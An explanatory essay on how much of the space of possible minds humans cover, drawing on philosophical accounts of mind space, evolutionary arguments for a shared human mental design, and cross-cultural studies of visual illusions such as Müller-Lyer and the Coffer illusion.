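# What human cognitive variation shows about the range of possible minds

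## What does it mean to ask how much of the space of possible minds humans cover?

Mind space is the set of all possible minds. Writers on the subject picture it as a map on which each mind's features fix its position, so similar minds lie close together. People occupy different points because they perceive, reason and feel in different ways, but they all share the same basic brain plan and evolutionary history. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what the spread of human minds shows. Some think that all of humanity occupies a tiny part of the map and that AI systems could appear almost anywhere else. Others think that current AI systems differ from people in much the way that people differ from one another.

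Both sides assume that it makes sense to ask how much of the space of possible minds humans cover. It does, but only once we make several choices that the map doesn't show.

### Where the picture comes from

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman put the idea forward in a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, recounts that Sloman expected many breaks in this space and rejected both a single line dividing things with minds from things without and a smooth transition from no mind to mind. Sloman called for a survey of what different minds can do and a study of how different "virtual machines" (roughly, the software that runs on a brain or a computer) might explain those abilities.

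Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, adopted the phrase. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan includes minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every form of AI that people might build. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) includes a diagram with axes for human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, and a brick in the bottom corner. The region of high capacity for consciousness and very low human-likeness is empty because Shanahan thinks the word "conscious" has no use when applied to something whose behaviour nobody can make sense of. Shanahan calls the diagram "obviously philosophically problematic" and says its purpose is rhetorical.

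The small-cluster side of the argument relies on an older drawing, which the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in a blog post, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). It places all humans in "a tiny little dot", on the grounds that the members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. An ellipse around the dot contains "transhuman" minds, perhaps much smarter than people but still recognisable as people. A wider region contains whatever those might grow into, and a sphere around that contains minds in general. The sphere lies within a larger space of optimization processes, meaning anything that searches out effective designs. Natural selection is in this larger space but outside the sphere of minds. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* nests the regions differently, with humans inside a small circle of all biological life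 and the rest of the map outside it. Yudkowsky does not name an axis or a unit in either description.

### What gets compared

A mind's position in the space of possible minds could depend on its architecture (what its parts are and how they work together), its abilities, its behaviour, its values, or its experience, if it has any. Two minds can be close in one of these respects and far apart in another. Identical twins start with the same genes but end up with different knowledge. A person and a chatbot can write the same paragraph through very different processes.

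The word "alien" has the same problem. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates several things that people mean by it when they talk about AI. A system may surpass humans at abilities people still recognise. It may have goals that diverge from human intentions but that people can describe. It may produce ideas that no human was likely to reach but that humans can follow once they see them. Or it may use internal distinctions for which humans have no concept at all, which is the possibility the paper focuses on. Showing that a system is not alien in one of these senses does not rule out the others.

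Shanahan points out that some aspects of consciousness nearly always occur together in humans, such as awareness of one's surroundings and the capacity to suffer, but that an AI system might have the first without the second. A map of human minds could use one axis for both, but including such a system would require a second axis that the human data would not have revealed.

### Why "how big" has no answer without a measure

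We can compare a person, an octopus and a language model by scoring each on six yes-or-no features. The distance between two minds is then the number of features on which they disagree. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and usually trained further to act as an assistant, and we assume the one in this example can only chat.

| Feature | Person | Octopus | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
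| Converses in a human language | yes | no | yes |
| Summarises a paper on request | yes | no | yes |
| Can discuss tennis | yes | no | yes |
| Perceives and acts through a body | yes | yes | no |
| Shares ancestors with other animals | yes | yes | no |
| Runs continuously, with no way to pause and resume it | yes | yes | no |

If we count only the first three rows, the person and the language model are at distance 0, and the octopus is 3 from both. If we count only the last three, the person and the octopus are at distance 0, and the language model is 3 from both. If we count all six, the octopus and the language model are 6 apart, and the person is halfway between them, 3 from each.

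Weighting the rows has the same effect. If each of the first three rows counts for *a* and each of the last three for *b*, the person is 3*a* from the octopus and 3*b* from the language model, so the language model is nearer exactly when *b* is smaller than *a*. Shanahan in effect chooses a large *b* by describing language models as very human-like in their command of language but in other respects more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, which all have bodies and share a biological heritage with people.

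The size of the human group also depends on the list. These six rows are human universals, so nearly all adults get the same score and humanity is a dot on the map. If the rows were instead items from a personality questionnaire, which psychologists write to tell people apart, humans would spread across the whole map, and the language model's answers would probably fall somewhere among theirs.

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* contains Yudkowsky's most quoted line on the subject, that two AI designs could resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. The post's evidence is ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. In the comments, a reader named Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but called this argument for it invalid. ATP synthase is a building block, and very different things can share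 building blocks. Every English document contains the word "the", but that does little to make *Hamlet* similar to a restaurant menu. Goetz's objection seems right, because people and petunias are similar in cell chemistry, which is not where anybody would look for a similarity of minds.

Even an agreed list of features may not let us measure how far apart two minds are. Yampolskiy quotes a proposal by Ivan Havel for an "intelligence space" with one axis for every conceivable ability. Some axes would have a proper scale, some would only rank minds as weaker or stronger, and some would only record yes or no. A ranking can show that one mind is more inventive than another, but not by how much, so it gives no way to weigh a difference in inventiveness against one in memory. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, doubts that comparing minds has to produce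 a number. It could instead produce a structured description of strengths and weaknesses under various conditions, like a good consumer report. Two years later, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman wrote that researchers still lacked a good set of concepts for describing and comparing designs.

A single scale of human-likeness is a poor way around these problems, because it puts humans at the top by definition and gives the same score to any two minds that are equally unlike people, however little they have in common with each other. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk with the same title as Shanahan's, that we should stop measuring all other minds against the human mind.

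How much humans cover is also a question about their share of the space, which is different from how far other minds are from them. If the space has ten axes, each with a lowest and a highest value, and humans span the middle half of every one, their share is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 part in 1,024. With a hundred axes, and humans spanning nine tenths of each, the share is about 0.003%. Yet in the ten-axis case, no possible mind is further from its nearest human than half the distance between the two most different humans. So humans could occupy a tiny part of mind space without any mind being very far from them. The dot diagram suggests both that humans occupy a small part of the space and that some minds are far from them, but the second claim needs its own evidence.

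The answer also depends on what counts as a mind. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post asked what "mind" meant, given that Yudkowsky excludes evolution and hesitates over AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Yampolskiy uses a broader definition, counting every program that would show intelligence if it had a suitable body, real or virtual. There are infinitely many such programs, so the human share is effectively zero even without comparing any minds.

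### Three readings of human variation

Suppose researchers did settle on features and a measure, and then plotted every known human mind. They could read the result in three ways. Mental imagery can serve as an example, since some people picture absent things vividly and others report no mental pictures at all.

The variation among known human minds might be a lower bound on the variation among possible minds. Humans are a subset of all minds, so the greatest distance between any two minds is at least the greatest distance between two humans, whichever measure one picks. For AI, this bound only supports claims about what could be true. For example, people without mental pictures hold conversations and jobs, so a mind can do those things without mental pictures, and an AI system might be able to do so too. The bound doesn't show how many AI systems will be like that, or how much further from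 the human average they could go.

We could infer much more from a representative sample, which is a set of cases whose spread matches that of the whole it comes from, as in a good opinion poll. If humans were such a sample of possible minds, we could use human frequencies to predict what AI systems would be like. Most of them would have the traits most people have, and a trait that no human shows would be rare among them. Language models are already a counterexample. They produce text one word or word-piece at a time, and Shanahan points out that a pause of any length between two of these pieces makes no difference to the output. No human brain can stop in the middle of a sentence for a week and then finish it as if nothing had happened. This is only one feature, and humans might still be representative in others, but anyone who thinks so needs to explain how one species with a single line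 of descent came to be a representative sample of all possible minds.

The remaining reading is that human variation is no guide. Yudkowsky's post comes close to this. He mainly advises against generalising over all of mind design space, and in favour of working out what a particular mind will do from how it is made. People who instead imagine themselves in the mind's place get a human answer, which is generally wrong. Yudkowsky allows that the answer is right in at least one case, since the person imagining is an example of a mind. So on this reading, the lower bound holds but isn't much use. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the same idea, is slightly milder and allows claims about what most mind designs have in common.

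### Two rival views

Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy both hold the small-cluster view, that all humans occupy a tiny part of mind space, so AI systems could differ from people far more than people differ from one another. Yampolskiy describes human minds as "very homogeneous" in body, brain design and knowledge, and considers the differences between them trivial compared with the full range of possible minds. *Artificial Fun* (2016) states the claim as fact, citing Yudkowsky. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy extends the view to all animals, describing animal intelligence as "only a single point (or a little cloud)" produced by one very specific kind of optimization. An essay on Pocket calls humans a "monoculture" compared with birds, whose minds are scattered widely across mind space, although this compares one species with thousands.

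The deflationary, familiar-range view holds that AI systems, at least those that people are building, differ from humans in ways and degrees already found among humans. Support for it is scattered across several works. In *Behaviourism's Revenge*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin (2025) describes a change within a decade from "deeply un-humanlike" tools with narrow purposes to systems that capture much of the complexity of humans. Pierucci and colleagues summarise the Persona Selection Model, proposed by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which a language model first learns from text to simulate a range of personas, or characters, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, one can analyse the assistant's beliefs and dispositions in approximately human psychological terms. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) describes "humanlike intelligence"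 as a compact region around human intelligence, containing natural and artificial minds similar enough for a single model to characterise them all at a suitable level of abstraction.

None of these goes as far as the full view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also discuss the hypothesis that the underlying model is itself an agent, possibly an inscrutable one, that only plays the assistant. Defining a humanlike region also does not by itself show which AI systems fall inside it.

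*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) fits neither camp, because it describes a language model's behaviour as very human-like on the surface and what goes on underneath as "radically exotic". Readers could take this as support for the familiar range if they care mostly about behaviour, or for the small cluster if they care about architecture.

### Possible, reachable and built

The two sides often mean different sets of minds. The largest set contains every possible mind, even those that nothing could ever produce. A smaller one contains the minds that evolution or engineers could reach from where they start. Evolution can only reach a mind through organisms that survive and breed. Engineers don't have this constraint, so Sloman takes the space of artificial designs to be "even larger, because less constrained" than the space of biological ones. The smallest set contains the minds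 that somebody will build, which depends as much on money, available data and commercial demand as on any principle.

The small-cluster view is mostly about the first set, and the familiar-range view about the third, so both can be true. The mistake is to treat a claim about one set as a claim about the other. Arbital, for instance, uses "Artificial Intelligence" as a name for everything outside the human dot. That definition is reasonable when the topic is all possible AI systems, but it poorly describes the systems that companies sell, which are not spread evenly over that space. Yampolskiy concedes that the minds engineers have designed make up "only a tiny region" of the map, though probably its best explored one.

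Where that region lies relative to the human one depends on how engineers build their systems. In an October 2025 interview that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy says that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" and not animals, because they train by imitation of humans and not by evolution. The difference between this process and the one that made human brains is a reason to expect the systems to differ from humans internally, but training on what humans have put on the internet is a reason to expect human-like behaviour. Karpathy also thinks that developers can and should make these systems more animal-like over time, which would move the third set.

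## Why would all humans share one mental design?

Yudkowsky based the dot on the biology of sexual reproduction. Anthropologists had reached a similar view, called psychic unity, more than a century earlier without using that biology. It holds that all humans share the same basic mental machinery. The genetic argument for psychic unity dates from 1990 and is quite strong, but its conclusion is narrower than the dot diagram suggests.

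### From Bastian to a list of universals

Adolf Bastian (1826–1905), a German ship's doctor who became an ethnographer, travelled for about twenty-five years and concluded that people everywhere inherit the same "elementary ideas". He thought geography and history turned these into the "folk ideas" of each people, which he considered secondary. Bastian never accepted Darwin's theory of evolution, so his original thesis did not explain why evolution would have kept human minds alike.

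Franz Boas, who had worked for Bastian in Berlin, attacked racist rankings of peoples in a 1911 book. Later anthropologists mostly studied how peoples differ, but Donald Brown of the University of California, Santa Barbara, collected what they have in common in a 1991 book. *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) defines human universals as features of culture, society, language, behaviour and mind that occur among all peoples on record. There are hundreds, and *Human Universals* (2002), Brown's list in a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker, includes baby talk, antonyms, false beliefs and beliefs about death.

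A list like this is weaker evidence for shared mental machinery than it looks. Brown admits that nobody knows the conditions in all societies and that most claims of universality do not rest on rigorous sampling. Some universals also don't reflect an innate mental design. The earliest human populations probably already had fire and cooking and took them wherever they went. Kinship terms exist everywhere partly because people everywhere have parents. A survey of societies can also miss differences between individuals. A reader of a Yudkowsky post on this subject mentioned face blindness, which might affect 2% of people and went unnoticed for a long time because people who have it find ways around it and don't talk about it.

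### The argument from sexual reproduction

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, gave a reason to expect psychic unity that does not depend on the survey results. They argue that ordinary mental tasks are hard. Seeing an object feels effortless, but researchers who tried to build machines that could do it discovered how much processing it takes. Most innate mental mechanisms are therefore probably complex adaptations, which are evolved traits, like the eye, that need many genes working together.

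The parts of such a mechanism depend on one another. An engineer who radically redesigns one part of a car engine must also redesign the other parts to match, or the engine won't run. A single gene can't specify a whole mechanism of this kind. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that a complex organ depends on hundreds or thousands of genes.

Sexual reproduction then breaks up any set of genes that only some people have. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. Suppose that only women carried the genes for building a womb, milk glands and the rest of the female reproductive system, and only men carried the genes for the male one. Their children would get some of each and a complete set of neither. The only way to make sure that hundreds of genes are all present when a body needs them is for everybody to have them. Men do in fact carry the genes for a womb. A switch early in development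 determines which of the two programs runs. (Tooby and Cosmides identified the switch as a gene for the H-Y antigen. Later in 1990, geneticists found that it is a different gene on the Y chromosome, now called SRY, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* puts numbers on the problem. Take an adaptation that needs six genes, and suppose that 10% of people have each gene, independently of the others. The chance that a person has all six is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. The same calculation for other frequencies, and for an adaptation that needs 100 genes, gives:

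| Share of people who have each gene | Share who have all 6 | Share who have all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 98.3% | 90% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |

For 90% of people to have a working adaptation that depends on six genes, each gene has to be present in about 98% of the population. If the adaptation depends on a hundred genes, each has to be present in 99.9%.

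The same arithmetic shows why rare genes of this kind don't become common. Suppose that having all six genes lets a person have 10% more children. If each gene has a frequency of 10%, only one carrier in 100,000 of any one gene has the other five, so the gene's average advantage is one part in a million. In a population of ten thousand, chance would outweigh that advantage. If each gene has a frequency of 50%, one carrier in 32 has the other five, and the average advantage is about 0.3%, which is large enough for natural selection to act on.

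The calculation is simplified. It treats a gene as something a person has or lacks, but people carry two copies of most genes. If 10% of the copies in a population are the useful version and one copy is enough, 19% of people have it, and the chance of having all six rises to about 1 in 21,000. If a person needs two copies, the chance falls to one in a trillion. The calculation also assumes that having only five of the six genes is useless, and that people inherit each gene independently. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Tooby and Cosmides accept that this can happen for a very small number of cooperating genes, but say that nobody has observed it in humans for 20 or more.

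### Why people still differ

People differ, partly for genetic reasons. Tooby and Cosmides deal with this by separating innate psychology, the evolved mechanisms and the programs that build them, from manifest psychology, people's observable traits and behaviour. The same innate mechanism gives different results in different circumstances, much as everybody's skin can form calluses but only some people have them.

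Genes can also change the settings of a mechanism without changing its design. One of their examples is snake phobia. If everybody has a mechanism for learning to fear snakes, but it takes more to set it off in some people than in others, then two people can have the same experiences and only one develop a phobia, which makes it look as if the other lacks the mechanism. They expect most heritable differences to be quantitative in this way, and compare the effect to 10,000 microscopic lesions scattered at random through everybody's brain, plus a few larger ones.

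Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is due to differences in their genes. Nearly everybody is born with two legs, so the heritability of leg number is about zero, even though genes build legs. Tooby and Cosmides argue that high heritability is usually a sign that a trait is not a complex adaptation, because selection would have removed the genetic variation. A trait can also be heritable when the mechanism behind it does not vary. If everybody follows the rule "be aggressive when it is likely to work", large and strong people will be more aggressive, and since size is heritable, aggressiveness will be too.

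They still have to explain why humans have so much genetic variation, and their answer is disease. Parasites go through many generations within one host's lifetime and adapt to its proteins, so it helps to have proteins that differ from one's neighbours'. They picture three houses with identical floor plans, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The people inside live in the same way, but termites that eat the wooden house can't move on to the brick one. Differences in personality would then be mostly a side effect of these differences in proteins.

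The philosopher David Buller describes the wider theory that grew out of this work, in which the mind consists of "hundreds or thousands" of genetically specified, special-purpose devices. But the argument from sexual reproduction would apply equally to a mind with one large general-purpose learning system, as long as building that system took many cooperating genes.

### Objections from genetics

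Yudkowsky's conclusion is stronger than the arithmetic supports. He argues that if gene B only works in the presence of gene A, then A must become nearly universal before selection favours B much, and that complex adaptations are therefore "necessarily universal". A commenter on his post correctly replied that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, if B does no harm in everybody else. If B gives people who have A 1% more children, its average advantage is still 0.2%, which is enough for it to spread in a large population. But this mostly changes how A and B become universal. If both are useful, both will keep spreading until nearly everybody has them, unless something stops them. The objection is stronger for adaptations that need only two or three genes. If half of all people have each of two genes, a quarter have both, so at any given time many people could have some small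 mechanism that the rest lack.

In some species, frequency-dependent selection stops one variant from replacing the others, because a trait is more useful the rarer it is. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of moths that can be brown or green. Birds learn to look for the more common colour, so the rarer colour does better and neither disappears. The same could hold for behaviour. Another commenter mentioned the giant Australian cuttlefish, in which some males pass themselves off as females to gain access to mates.

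Tooby and Cosmides reply that every individual can carry the genes for all of these distinct types, with a switch determining which one develops. They think an environmental cue usually makes a better switch than a gene, since it lets an animal develop into whichever type suits its surroundings. Yudkowsky is stricter and allows only one exception to psychic unity, which is sex differences where selection pulls males and females in opposite directions.

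This reply preserves the claim about genes but weakens the claim about minds. A worker ant and a queen can have the same genes, and so do a caterpillar and the butterfly it turns into. If one set of genes can produce creatures that different, sharing genes for complex adaptations does not guarantee that humans have similar minds. Tooby and Cosmides also note that nobody has found any physically distinct human types apart from the sexes and the stages of life. That is a good reason to doubt that hidden mental types exist, but it is an observation about humans and doesn't follow from how sexual reproduction works.

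In some species, a whole block of genes also avoids the reshuffling. In the ruff, a wading bird, some males defend a small territory, others hang around the territory holders, and a few look like females. Küpper, Stocks and colleagues (2016), in *A supergene determines highly divergent male reproductive morphs in the ruff*, traced these types to a reversed stretch of chromosome containing roughly a hundred genes. The reversed stretch doesn't pair up properly with the normal version, so birds pass it on in one piece. The ruff is a counterexample to Tooby and Cosmides's claim that sets of genes that differ between individuals cannot "in principle" specify different coordinated designs within a species. Nobody has found a block like this behind a human personality type, so humans may well share one mental design, but that would be a fact about our chromosomes rather than a necessity.

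The biologist David Sloan Wilson discussed useful genetic differences in a 1994 paper, "Adaptive genetic variation and human evolutionary psychology". His 1996 paper with Robinson deals with both genetic variation and plasticity, the capacity of one design to develop differently in different environments, in a single population of pumpkinseed sunfish that contains different feeding types. Evolution can evidently produce both in the same population.

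Evidence on human personality has come to count against part of Tooby and Cosmides's view, which was that most heritable differences in personality are noise or side effects. In 2007 Lars Penke and two colleagues argued that these differences are maintained by balancing selection, in which different levels of a trait do best in different circumstances. Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, found that later evidence fits this account, since most personality traits seem to be neither neutral nor under steady selection in one direction. The differences may well matter to survival and reproduction, then. But they could still be differences in the settings of shared mechanisms, and Tooby and Cosmides explicitly allowed for useful variation of that kind.

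### How far can small changes go?

Kaj Sotala's 2010 post *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, which summarizes Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, gives reasons to think that differences in settings can be significant. Cochran and Harpending agree that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the 50,000 years or so since they began to spread out of their ancestral environment, but argue that simple changes spread much faster and add up. For example, 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, nobody in central and northern Europe seems to have had the gene for digesting milk as an adult, and about 80% of people there have it now.

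Dogs show how much behaviour can differ between animals that share one design. People domesticated them from wolves about 15,000 years ago, and most of today's breeds are no more than a couple of centuries old. A Border collie learns a new command after about 5 repetitions and then obeys it 95% of the time, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100 repetitions to reach 25%. No breed has a complex organ that the others lack, so these differences evidently come from adjustments to the design they share.

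About 85% of human genetic variation is between members of the same local group, and only 7% is between what researchers at the time called races. Tooby and Cosmides take this as evidence that ethnic groups are not different types of human. But dog breeds differ a lot, even though about 70% of the genetic variation in dogs is within breeds. Many small genetic differences that push a trait in the same direction can separate two groups on that trait, even if most of the genetic variation is within each group.

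This shows only that such differences are possible. Dog breeders choose which animals mate to produce particular traits, generation after generation, and nobody has done that to people. Cochran and Harpending also claim that recent selection made some human populations mentally different from others. That claim is highly contested, and neither dog breeds nor milk digestion is evidence for it.

The arithmetic makes it very unlikely that a few people have an elaborate mechanism that everybody else lacks, which is why Yudkowsky says there can't be any X-Men. Another gap in the argument is that a few people could still lack a mechanism that everybody else has, because one harmful mutation can be enough to disable it. A commenter suggested that if mutations often disable the less critical mechanisms, and selection is slow to remove the damage, most people might be missing several. Humans could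 then vary quite a lot in which mechanisms they lack.

### Shared machinery that people learn

In *Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) argues that people acquire many of the most distinctively human mental mechanisms by learning from others, rather than inheriting them through genes. Reading is the clearest case. Skilled readers have specialised mental machinery for it, which cannot be a genetic adaptation because writing is only about 5,000 years old. Children build it by learning from people who already have it. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking develop in much the same way. In her account, genes provide a "starter kit" that includes a more tolerant temperament than other apes have, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general learning.

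Tooby and Cosmides reply to any theory based on learning that something has to do the learning. A procedure that a child learns must come from an earlier procedure, and since that can't go on forever, some procedures must be innate. Heyes can accept all of this, since the starter kit supplies those innate procedures, but disagrees with Tooby and Cosmides about how much it contains.

If Heyes is even partly right, people share a mental design for two reasons. The argument from sexual reproduction explains why they have the same starter kit, but not why they all learn to read one another's minds. That would depend on growing up among people who already do it. Mental machinery learned this way could change within a few generations, and it could differ between societies in ways the genetic argument doesn't rule out.

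### Do all humans make the same faces?

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for psychic unity is that people in every known culture show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions. He calls this a "startling confirmation of evolutionary biology", because it is hard to see why a smile in particular should mean happiness. Brown also counts smiles and frowns as universals.

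In the classic study, *Constants Across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (1971), Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen told short stories to Fore people in New Guinea, who had had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to choose the photograph of a face that fitted each story. The Fore mostly chose the expected face, although adults did not reliably tell fear from surprise.

Later studies found more variation. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) showed photographs to adolescents in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. Most of them saw anger or a threat in the wide-eyed gasp that Westerners take for fear. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research and concluded that even within one culture, people often feel angry without scowling and scowl without feeling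 angry. But in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to analyze about 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that sixteen kinds of expression tended to appear in similar situations everywhere, and that world regions shared about 70% of the pattern. Some of that similarity might come from people copying what they see in films and online.

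People probably share strong tendencies in how they move their faces, while culture has a lot of influence over when they do it and how others interpret it. That fits psychic unity, given the distinction between innate and manifest psychology. But because this distinction makes psychic unity compatible with either result, the result is weaker evidence for it. If identical expressions everywhere would have been a startling confirmation of psychic unity, then the Trobriand gasp must count at least a little against it. The same applies to perception, where Brown notes that some optical illusions do not work on everybody.

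### Other designs

The argument from sexual reproduction is about variation within a species, so it applies to chimpanzees as well as humans. *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)* (2017), a look back at Brown's book, reports that primatologists have identified more than 100 "chimpanzee universals", behaviours that occur in every chimpanzee population they have studied carefully. Human minds should therefore form one fairly tight cluster and chimpanzee minds another. Neither the argument nor the lists of universals can show how far apart the clusters are, because neither compares the two species.

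Tooby and Cosmides remark that engineers, unlike mutations, can change many parts of a design at once so that they still fit together, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post makes the same point about human artefacts in general. This removes one reason for expecting AI systems to resemble people or one another. Yudkowsky rightly mocks film scripts in which a calm AI loses its temper under stress and makes an angry human face, because the writers have assumed a resemblance without giving a cause for it. But engineers may still build AI systems that resemble people or one another.

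Yudkowsky's post concludes that "Having been born of sexuality, we must all be very nearly clones". With some allowance for missing parts, unusual settings and learned machinery, that is a fair description of how the genes for complex adaptations are distributed among humans. Billions of people who inherited one design from common ancestors are therefore close to a single example of a mind. The diagram shows human minds as a small dot inside a sphere of possible minds, but evidence for the size of that sphere has to come from outside human genetics.

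## How differently do people from different cultures perceive and reason?

People who share the same mental design can still develop minds that work differently, because experience shapes the brain as it grows. Children in different cultures have different experiences, so comparing cultures gives a rough measure of how much experience can change the mind. The measure is rough because researchers have to ask the same question in different languages, and some of the people they ask have never taken a test. Partly for this reason, the most famous cultural difference in perception now looks doubtful, but some others are well supported.

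The kind of difference matters as well as its size. People in one society may lack an ability that people elsewhere have, or they may have it but not usually use it. If a few minutes of instruction remove a difference, people probably had the ability already.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with ordinary arrowheads at its ends (<—>) looks shorter than an equally long line with the arrowheads reversed (>—<). In the 1960s, the psychologist Marshall Segall and colleagues showed twelve drawings of it to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world. They counted how often each person chose the line that the illusion makes look longer. Students in Evanston, Illinois, chose that line often. People in many other groups chose it less often, and San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa hardly seemed to see the illusion.

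Segall's explanation was that people learn the illusion from the corners of carpentered rooms and buildings. The line that looks longer has the shape of a room's far corner, where the edge between two walls meets the ceiling and the floor. The line that looks shorter has the shape of a building's near corner, seen from outside. People who grow up among such corners might learn to treat the first shape as further away, and so as bigger than it appears. Without that experience, they would not learn this and would see two equal lines.

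Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan made this their leading example in a 2010 paper, "The weirdest people in the world?". They argued that psychologists draw conclusions about all humans from people who are WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They reported that 96% of participants in studies in leading journals came from Western industrialized countries, which have 12% of the world's population. *Global minds and local contexts*, an article on cultural psychology, reports that 68% of samples in six prominent journals came from the United States in the first survey, and still 67% more than a decade later.

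If most of the people psychologists have measured come from a few similar societies, human minds probably vary more than the measurements show, and a lower bound on the range of possible minds based on those measurements is too low.

The WEIRD critique doesn't depend on the Müller-Lyer illusion, which has turned out to be a poor example of it. In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) call the claim that culture creates the illusion "almost certainly false", citing five lines of evidence.

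Some other animals also see the Müller-Lyer illusion. Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, and then showed them the illusion. The fish chose the line that looks longer to people, although they had grown up in a tank with gravel and plants. So did every pigeon, parakeet and capuchin monkey for which researchers reported individual results. In one study, British pet dogs did not, even though they live among as many right angles as people do.

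The pattern that people supposedly learn from buildings also occurs in natural scenes. Two researchers scanned outdoor scenes with a laser to measure the distance to every point, then looked for places where the image matched the two shapes in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The shape that looks longer tended to come from physically longer things. Adding scenes with buildings did not change this result.

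The illusion also works without straight lines. Semicircles, groups of dots, or faces that look towards or away from one another can replace the arrowheads.

People also experience the Müller-Lyer illusion by touch. In one experiment, blindfolded people traced raised ridges with a finger, and one ridge had to be about 30% longer than the other before the two felt equal. The figure for the visual version was 28%. The carpentry theory doesn't explain the tactile illusion, because touching a room corner doesn't produce the arrowhead shape that the eye sees.

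The last line of evidence comes from nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, who had dense cataracts from birth. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye. The eyepatch came off two days later, and the children took the test soon afterward. All nine saw the illusion in every version. Henrich and colleagues object that the sample is tiny, the measure is crude, and the children may have had some sight when they were younger. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children guessing at random would all answer this way only once in 512 tries, and that people blind all their lives feel the touch version of the illusion as strongly as sighted people do.

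All of this counts against the idea that culture creates the illusion. It is weaker evidence against the idea that culture changes its strength, since guppies could see the illusion and students in Evanston could still be more susceptible to it than the San. The original data on that question are of low quality. Segall's team worked through interpreters and could not be sure what participants had understood. One tester admitted to an urge to make people reconsider unexpected answers. The team excluded more than half of the participants in some groups, and the Zulu scores would have been closer to the Western ones if everyone had been kept. Only the Zulu and the San lived mainly in round houses, and the Bété of Ivory Coast, who lived in rectangular ones, were among the three groups least susceptible to the illusion.

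Other researchers' results don't follow a simple pattern either. Around 1905, W. H. R. Rivers found that the illusion was stronger among two forest peoples in India than among the English. More recently, *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation* compared three countries where right angles are common and found that Spaniards were more susceptible than Japanese participants. Schooling doesn't seem to explain much. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes an experiment in Chennai, India, that included 66 adults who could not read and 62 who had at least ten years of education.

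### Rectangles and circles in Namibia

The best recent evidence that culture affects vision comes from the Himba, a people of rural Namibia whose traditional villages have round huts. Ivan Kroupin of the London School of Economics and his colleagues showed villagers the Coffer illusion, a pattern of lines that most Western viewers see as rows of sunken rectangular panels. The pattern also contains circles in the spaces between the panels. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of participants from the United States and the United Kingdom saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of villagers saw only circles or saw them first.

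The researchers asked people what they saw, and then whether they could see any other shapes. They also tested people in a Namibian town. blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025) gives the full results:

| Group | Only rectangles | Rectangles, then circles | Circles, then rectangles | Only circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK | 81% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Namibian town | about 1% | 13% | 67% | 19% |
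| Himba villages | under 2% | under 3% | 48% | 48% |

About half of the villagers reported rectangles at some point, but only a fifth of the US and UK participants ever reported circles, so the Western participants more often failed to report one of the two shapes. But most people who see only rectangles can find the circles once told where to look. The two groups therefore seem to differ in which of two available interpretations comes to mind first.

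The townspeople's results were much closer to the villagers' than to the Westerners', although the townspeople live among more rectangular buildings than the villagers do. This is consistent with buildings having a modest effect, but also with the effect coming from something else that differs between Namibia and the West.

*Beyond Muller-Lyer* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to other illusions and presents the results as evidence against Amir and Firestone. In the café wall illusion, rows of offset dark and light tiles make parallel lines look slanted. In the curvature blindness illusion, shading makes wavy lines look like zigzags. Most villagers saw both sets of lines as they are. The villagers' answers were overwhelmingly different from the Western ones for four of the study's six illusions, with the townspeople in between, according to the *Science* news story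 quoted in *Culture literally changes how we see the world. Really!* (2025).

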